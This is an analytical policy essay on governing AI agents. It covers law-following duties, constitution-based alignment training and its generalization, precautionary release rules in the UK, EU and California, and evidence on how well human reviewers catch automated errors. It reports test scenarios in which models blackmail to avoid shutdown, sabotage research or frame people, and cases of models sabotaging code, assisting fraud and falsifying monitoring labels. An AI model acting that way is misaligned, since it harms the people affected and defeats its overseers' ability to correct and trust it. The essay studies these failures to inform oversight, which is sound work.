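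O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. A legal person, such as a company, can usually own property, sign contracts, and sue, as well as owe duties to others. A legislature could impose a duty on AI agents without granting these rights, for example by enacting that they must not falsify official records. A court could then find that an agent had acted unlawfully, even though the agent had no money or rights. People would bear the consequences, since the office using the agent might have to compensate the claimants and the provider might have to correct or withdraw the software. Similarly, under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for a collision, and the ship's owner bears the loss.

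One reason to place a duty on the agent, as well as on the office or the provider, is that fraud normally requires intent. If the agent marks the appeals as withdrawn on its own initiative, no human intended it, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. A court could still find that the agent breached a duty defined by the act alone. But a legislature could get the same result by making the office liable for false records however they arise. The agent's "duty" would then matter mainly as a standard for the conduct developers should train for.

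Existing law may also be a poor standard for that purpose. Some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a vast scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives the example of many sophisticated agents learning to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Some rules, such as the one excusing a missed appointment for "good reason", are too vague to follow mechanically. An agent that refused to act whenever the law was unclear would do very little work. Plenty of bad conduct is legal, so a law-following agent would carry out a cruel policy as long as it was lawful.

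### Constitutions for models

Developers therefore write down standards that go beyond the law. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution, a statement of how its model Claude should act and why. Publishing it does not change the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the document to set those numbers.

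Language models write large amounts of text about the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who follow it, and the new model learns from these much as it learned from its original training text. It then trains on example conversations. In one set, users ask for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on their main tests was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for responses that the developer prefers.

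The constitution has influenced the finished model through examples, and the model does not look it up before acting. The developer has to find out by experiment how far that influence reaches.

### Whether the training carries over

In Kutasov and colleagues' main tests, the model acts as an agent in a fictional organisation and finds that it could reach its goal by misbehaving. In one scenario it can block its own shutdown by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. In others it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

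The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate dropped to about 3 percent, and with more examples of that sort it dropped to about 1 percent.

Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on close copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth as much data. This is the more important result because the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the model only gave advice, with no tools and no goal of its own. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the close copies. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were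 not about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the gains from this kind of training.

Other work supports the same conclusion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, so the results are weaker evidence about faults nobody has yet thought of.

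Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the test reduced its blackmail almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. The test had not revealed this problem. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who leads similar work at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

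These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalized and others did not, and acknowledge that they do not fully understand why the better ones work. Developers lack a way to predict how far a given piece of training will generalize before they try it. That may change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, a subject it describes as still dominated by qualitative arguments.

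*Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the new name weakened the model's connection to the character that its safety training had shaped. Many firms that build products on someone else's model give the assistant a name of their own. If later models behave the same way, simply renaming the assistant could undermine the built-in conduct on which these firms rely. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to questions about what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

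For law-following AI, the evidence outside such experiments is mixed at best. Anthropic has published four case studies in which leading models from several developers acted badly, for example by sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. A model that assists fraud does not refuse illegal actions as reliably as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, whatever its developer's documents prescribe.

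### Where the uncertainty goes

Relying on performance can get around the developers' uncertainty, since nobody needs to know why a Waymo car brakes to count how often it hits someone. But the count is informative only if the system is used in situations similar to those in which the record was collected, and if somebody notices the failures. Crashes leave wreckage and Waymo has to report them, whereas a claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit may give up and leave no other trace of the mistake. The welfare office could issue thousands of these refusals and still believe that its record was clean.

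Relying on design mostly shifts the office's uncertainty from what the agent will do to whether it will behave as trained in situations that nobody tested. This is an improvement if the training usually works, and the fall from 22 to about 1 percent suggests that it can. But at a failure rate of 1 percent, an office that handles 10,000 claims a month would still see 100 failures a month, and the rate in a welfare office could be very different from the rate in a fictional story about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations.

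Checking the agent's reasons might help close the gap, since a model that refuses to falsify appeals because doing so is illegal is more reassuring than one that refuses because the request looked like a test. Developers have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Lindsey reports that this written reasoning is becoming less informative, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without it.

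### A supplement to oversight

Built-in compliance can be worth having even if it is unreliable. Suppose an AI agent at the welfare office would otherwise take 100 unlawful steps a year, training prevents 90 of them, and a caseworker catches 40 percent of whatever remains. The caseworker alone would let 60 unlawful steps through, the training alone 10, and the two together 6. Adding the caseworker to the training therefore stops four more unlawful steps a year, and a critic of oversight might reasonably ask whether that justifies a salary.

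It may, because the caseworker's checks are also how the office knows that the number is 10. If the office stops checking and a software update raises it to 50, the agent's own reports may not reveal the change. Utah's weekly samples also serve both purposes, which is a reason to keep checking some decisions, though not necessarily all of them, even after a system has done well for years.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the caseworker's misses are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent misreads a rule, it may produce a clear, confident explanation based on the misreading that persuades the caseworker. Checks work better when they draw on something the agent did not write, such as the original claim or a phone call to the claimant.

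Built-in compliance and oversight conflict in one case. Suppose a caseworker suspends a payment and the agent concludes that the suspension is illegal. An agent that merely declines to carry out the suspension leaves the caseworker free to do it by hand, but one that restores the payment afterwards has overruled its overseer and may have got the law wrong. Kutasov and colleagues generated their best examples of the model resisting temptation with an instruction to object openly to a rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Recital 73 of the AI Act similarly pairs built-in constraints with responsiveness to the operator. An agent designed this way could refuse to falsify the appeals but would not resist a caseworker who switched it off, even if switching it off was a mistake.

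## The view that systems without demonstrated control should not be released

A welfare office that trusts neither its reviewers nor its agent's training can refuse to install the agent until somebody shows that people can control it. On the precautionary view, this should be the rule for everyone, and developers should not release a system unless they can demonstrate that people can oversee it.

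The stricter reading of Article 14 already comes close to this rule for high-risk uses. However, most providers assess their own compliance, and the article does not cover general-purpose models as such. Supporters of the precautionary view want a public body to assess the evidence before release, and want the most capable models included.

### Who loses when nobody knows

The burden of proof determines whether a company can sell a product before anyone knows if it is safe. The company can do so if a regulator must prove that the product is dangerous, but not if the company must first prove that it is safe.

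In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she held up approval because the company's evidence of safety was too weak. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. A few were American, because Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors while its application was pending.

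There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on an AI developer. It has the model, the test records and the money for more tests. It also chooses the release date, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. But the developer benefits from a favourable result, so most versions of the proposal add an independent check.

The precautionary principle in environmental law is weaker than this view. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This allows governments to act early but does not require companies to prove safety. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a report by the UN human rights office goes further and says states should refrain from deploying certain systems,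 or prohibit specific uses, where the risks cannot be effectively reduced. The report lists welfare administration among the areas where the precautionary principle may require stronger limits.

How long to wait before release depends on what testing could reveal in that time. Suppose a new system is dangerous with probability *p*. If it is safe, each year of use brings a benefit *B*. If it is dangerous, release does irreversible harm *H*. A year of testing would expose a share *d* of dangerous systems. Waiting a year therefore forgoes an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B* and prevents an expected harm of *p* × *d* × *H*, and it is worthwhile when the harm prevented is larger than the benefit lost. With a benefit of £1 billion and a harm of £100 billion, a perfect test justifies the wait if the chance of danger is above about 1 percent. If the test exposes only one in five dangerous systems,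 the chance must be above about 5 percent. If no useful test exists, waiting helps only if researchers use the year to develop one.

### Medicines and nuclear plants

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has compared AI with medicines, which can also do enormous good and a lot of damage. She argued, in remarks reported by Computer Weekly, that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Britain's communications and data protection regulators, by contrast, have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

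A drug company tests a medicine on a few people, then on larger groups, and a regulator weighs the benefits against the risks. The regulator can approve medicines that cause harm, such as chemotherapy drugs. Approval does not rule out undiscovered risks, because by the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore continue to monitor medicines after approval and can withdraw them.

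Licensing of the kind used for medicines suits the welfare office's fraud software fairly well, because the software has one use and the office can count its mistakes, but it suits general-purpose models badly. A trial can establish whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but no trial covers everything people might ask a model to do. Developers also revise their models often, whereas an approved pill keeps the same molecule. And a model can do harm before it goes on sale. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, models acted against outsiders during tests, so a licence that applied only from the date of sale would have come too late.

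In Britain, an operator needs a licence before it builds a nuclear reactor, and must give the Office for Nuclear Regulation a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough. Under the regulator's guidance, accidents at a new plant should pose a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 to a person living nearby, and the objective is 1 in a million. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

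Engineers can estimate such small risks because they know how often the parts of a nuclear plant fail. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and an independent spare does the same, both fail together about once in a million attempts. The engineers then correct for anything that could disable both, such as a flood. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Using a second copy of a model to check the first adds little, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. The nuclear comparison is a good precedent for who should carry the burden of proof and for setting a risk limit above zero, but AI developers cannot yet calculate the risk in the same way.

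### Two parliamentary committees

In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks.

It calls for an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Tools for shopping or planning a party would face light requirements. Anyone wanting to provide or deploy a system "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights" would need prior approval. Requiring approval would go further than the self-assessment that the EU's AI Act mostly relies on. Companies throughout the supply chain would also have to investigate and prevent unacceptable risks, in proportion to their role. A single independent regulator would enforce the rules and could take systems off the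 market.

Besides approval, the committee recommends bans. Some concern particular uses, such as subliminal techniques. The broadest would prohibit developing or providing very powerful AI that could do grave, widespread damage, including AI able to "evade effective human control". The passage, which Rijo quotes, gives two examples: artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses them.

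The ban would be hard to apply as worded. Almost any capable system carries some risk of serious harm, and the ban has no threshold for how probable that harm must be. It also covers development, so someone would have to judge a system's capabilities before it exists. A limit on the computing power used in training would be one workable but crude substitute. The committee leaves the list of banned practices to a public consultation, which would have to deal with these problems.

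The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar diagnosis in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) focuses on the most capable models and identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

| Gap | What can happen as a result |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Each developer decides how much risk the public runs |
| No legal power of access to models | A developer refuses to let the AI Security Institute test a model |
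| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has only the developer's word |
| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | A model does damage before its release |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | A developer releases a model after a week of tests |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A second company repeats the first one's mistake |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Officials who find a serious fault can only ask the developer to act |
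| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once its files are public |
| Inadequate liability and redress | An injured person finds nobody to sue |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An employee who sees a danger stays quiet |

Several of these gaps depend on one another. Officials can make little use of a power to halt deployment if they have no access to the model, are not told about incidents and have no agreed threshold for acting. The AI Security Institute has expertise, but it relies on voluntary cooperation for access. Ritchie makes the same complaint in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that regulators may need to block some models from being built.

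The business committee thinks no single remedy is enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be very strict if Parliament made it an obligation of result, but much milder if it were an obligation of means. The committee says the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

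Ministers have so far accepted little of this. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's formal answer to the human rights committee came on 20 November, a few days after the two-month deadline, and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

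### California's shutdown bill

California came close to enacting a precautionary law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety plan, test the model and hire outside auditors each year. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

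An early version of the bill required "reasonable assurance", rather than certainty, that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. In August 2024 legislators changed this to "reasonable care", which is easier to meet because it depends more on the developer's conduct than on the result.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill also ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards even to the basic functions of large models.

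The point about small models is sound, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than none. The point about settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so even if its developer sells it for answering customers' emails.

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer could comply by disclosing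 weak safeguards and following them as described, although public pressure might lead it to improve them.

### International promises

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposals resemble California's second law more than its first. They followed a warning from the AI Security Institute that abilities could outrun control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

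- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The government hopes that the G20 countries will adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, but accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit.

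The first guardrail covers both supervision and intervention, which many oversight policies do not. But Burnham has not said what should happen to a system that fails it. A precautionary rule would bar the developer from releasing the system. Without such a rule, a developer could accept the principle, fail to meet it and keep selling the system.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, has the same weakness. Its signers, who include six countries and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promise shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objects that the Call lacks force, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate", and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text, published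 in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but whoever has the model can still be required to prove it safe.

In a non-binding request on 23 November, reported by Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year.

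### What opponents object to

Opponents point first to the cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A large supplier can spread its costs over many customers, but a small firm with two customers may not be able to absorb them. Approval by a regulator would also add months of waiting.

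Countries also worry about falling behind. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 that Britain could lose international influence and become dependent on foreign technology firms if it focused narrowly on safety, as SCL reported. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker described the United States as afraid of falling behind China, and Britain as afraid of impeding growth. The speaker argued that regulation and growth are compatible.

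The business committee argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If safety rules increase trust, they may help growth. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but more than a billion people already use AI under fairly light rules, so lack of trust is evidently not always the obstacle. A better reply is that people can keep using older models when a new one is withheld, so the country loses only the new model's improvements over them.

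The lack of agreed tests is harder to answer. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without a recognised test, a regulator might refuse every system, or approve any that came with enough documentation. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Supporters of the precautionary view can reply that companies will develop tests faster if they cannot sell without them. That may work for hiring software, where it is clear what counts as a mistake, but it is less certain to work for an ability that nobody has yet defined.

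Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could bar them from selling to British customers, but could not stop them from developing a dangerous model or releasing it elsewhere. A ban on development in Britain alone would mainly affect laboratories there, such as Google DeepMind in London, and Google could move the work abroad. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee that they would welcome more uniform global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Such standards would help, but a company gives up nothing by supporting them before they exist.

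The last objection is that society does not require certainty from any technology. In *Ex machina* (2022), law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as burdensome and in places unclear. The draft required overseers to "fully understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, and training data to be "free of errors". Nobody could meet either requirement for a large neural network. The final Act requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", and data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", so the objection is weaker against the Act than it was against the draft. It also has little force against SB 1047, which prohibited only unreasonable risks. It applies to Burnham's statement that humans must "always" retain control, if anyone means to enforce "always" literally.

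### A threshold short of certainty

Both sides could accept a test that compares a system with one defined use to whatever it would replace. Before the welfare office lets software refuse claims, an independent tester could compare caseworkers using the software with caseworkers working alone. The provider would have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the new arrangement wrongly refuses fewer claimants and that staff can reverse its mistakes. Opponents of heavier regulation would know the standard in advance and could reasonably ask for a deadline for the regulator's decision, while supporters of precaution would get evidence from someone other than the provider. The office could then introduce the software in stages, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions, and stop if errors increased.

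There is no such baseline for the most capable models. Adopting the nuclear objective of 1 in a million would not solve the problem, because demonstrating that rate by trials alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure, all resembling real use. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has offered a simpler test. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* quotes him as calling AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Read literally, this test might rule out models that developers have already released, since Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's fictional tests. It also confuses what a model can do with what it tends to do, since a weak model may attempt blackmail and fail, while a far more powerful one may never try.

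A more workable rule would give the developer two ways to satisfy an independent assessor. The developer could show that the model lacks a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking out of the company's computers. Failing that, it could show that named safeguards would contain the model even if the model tried to use that ability. A developer that could do neither could not release the model and would also have to restrict its own use of it. Supporters of precaution could accept this rule because missing evidence would still count against release. Their opponents might accept it because most developers would pass at the first step, and only a few would have to prove that their safeguards work.

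They would still disagree about who should decide if the assessor and the developer draw different conclusions from the same tests. The business committee would leave the decision to an elected government, while SB 53 leaves it to the developer. Those who want superintelligence banned outright would probably refuse the bargain for such systems because a mistaken approval might be irreversible.

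## Can a human overseer catch the errors?

Developers and employers who must name a safeguard often name a person who checks the system's work. These reviewers catch errors, but they miss many and overturn some correct outputs.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose the welfare office's software refuses 1,000 claims, and 20 of the refusals are wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and overturns 3 percent of the 980 right ones. The review corrects 12 errors, leaves 8 and creates about 29, so the total rises from 20 to about 37.

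The condition given earlier for when review reduces errors follows from the same bookkeeping. With an error rate *e* (here 2 percent), a catch rate *c* (60 percent) and a false-override rate *s* (3 percent), the share of wrong outputs after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review helps if this is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e*(1 − *c*) from both sides gives:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

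For this caseworker, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.0294, so review does harm. Solving for *e* gives *e* > *s*/(*c* + *s*), so the caseworker's review would help only if the software were wrong more than about 4.8 percent of the time.

Review would reduce the number of errors only if the caseworker also overturned fewer right refusals. A caseworker who caught all 20 wrong refusals but still overturned 3 percent of the 980 right ones would leave 29 errors, more than the original 20. One who caught 60 percent of the wrong refusals could overturn at most 12 of the right ones without increasing the total.

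Counting errors again gives them all equal weight. The caseworker in the example reverses the wrongful refusal of 12 entitled people but also pays about 29 people who were not entitled. If the office thinks a wrongful refusal does more than two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer can see, how many cases they have already reviewed and how often the software fails, although the formula makes it look fixed for each reviewer.

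### Professionals and a biased recommender

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that people make with automated systems. In an omission error, the person misses a fault because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without considering information that contradicts it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist recommendations that they knew might be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided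 how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

One group of 460 people decided without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from "generic" software that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

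The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair software. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair software and turned into discrimination against women with the generic software. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair software did not reduce nationality bias.

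Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the rival's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the software every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. That label can mislead, because the people who saw the generic software were still influenced by its bias even though they ignored much of its useful advice. Across their more than 5,700 choices, a small shift in one direction was enough to change who got the jobs and loans.

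The overseers in the experiment could reject any recommendation, but their task was unusually hard in one respect. They saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic software used, and could not ask questions or check references.

In other experiments, people followed the machine more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which participants given simulated hiring advice picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the bias in the advice. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

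### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Because individual experiments can give conflicting results, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread in scores.

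On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. Participants used AI to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right about 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In the formula, that would mean they catch more of the AI's errors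 and overturn fewer of its correct answers.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The newer evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This does not show that the loss has grown from the earlier 0.23, because the two sets of studies cover different tasks and the margins of error overlap.

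The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few researchers measure how the AI performs alone. The agents that extracted the numbers may also have made mistakes, and humans checked only a small part of their work. Still, two largely separate bodies of research have consistent results, even though the technology has changed a lot.

An office that now relies on caseworkers alone can expect software to help them. There is less reason to expect that adding a caseworker who has the last word will improve on the software alone, especially if the software is the more accurate of the two. These findings concern average performance, so they provide little evidence of whether a person would catch the one catastrophic output in a million, which hardly any experiment of this size could test.

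### Caseworkers in the field

Most of this research took place in laboratories or online. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks or present no data. Research on child protection is an exception, and its results are more encouraging.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. Software gave each report a risk score, and some of the scores were wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the software had miscalculated data on families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and the staff could look up the correct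 records themselves.

*Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in American child protection with a sample of 4,681. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams deciding which reports to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care. Children in that group later had fewer hospital stays for conditions associated with maltreatment. The teams investigated the same share of families overall, so they had apparently become better at choosing which ones to investigate. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also halved.

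This is strong evidence that a tool can help professionals, because it measures what happened to the children, not just whether an answer matched a key. It does not show that the professionals did better than the tool would have alone, since no group of families had their cases decided only by the score. The hotline study comes closer to showing people correcting a machine, but they had the means to discover the machine's fault.

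### The Tempe crash

Monitoring a working machine is harder than reviewing files, because most of the time there is nothing to decide. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

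Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and each time it ignored her previous positions, so it never recognized that someone was crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, to allow for false alarms and let the operator take control. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

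An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. But the operator had three weeks' training and had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. Earlier that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same section of road, without consequence. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industry which found that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when the failures are rare. So as software makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. A reviewer who met the condition for useful review when the software was new may no longer meet it after the software improves.

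Uber had also removed or neglected safeguards that might have compensated for the operator's inattention. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

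When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed cameras that sent an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These are sensible responses, though we cannot tell from a single crash how much each one helps.

### Approving what an agent does

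Many programmers now monitor AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe. Users' rejection of 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work is more telling, although they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. People evidently do push back on decisions that they care about and can understand. Many also avoid the requests altogether by switching off permission checks, which are off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

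Anthropic also ran a direct test. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check. Even so, the 13.6 percent catch rate would need a very large upward correction before human review could count as a dependable safeguard. A needless refusal does a programmer little harm here, so the weakness is almost entirely the low catch rate.

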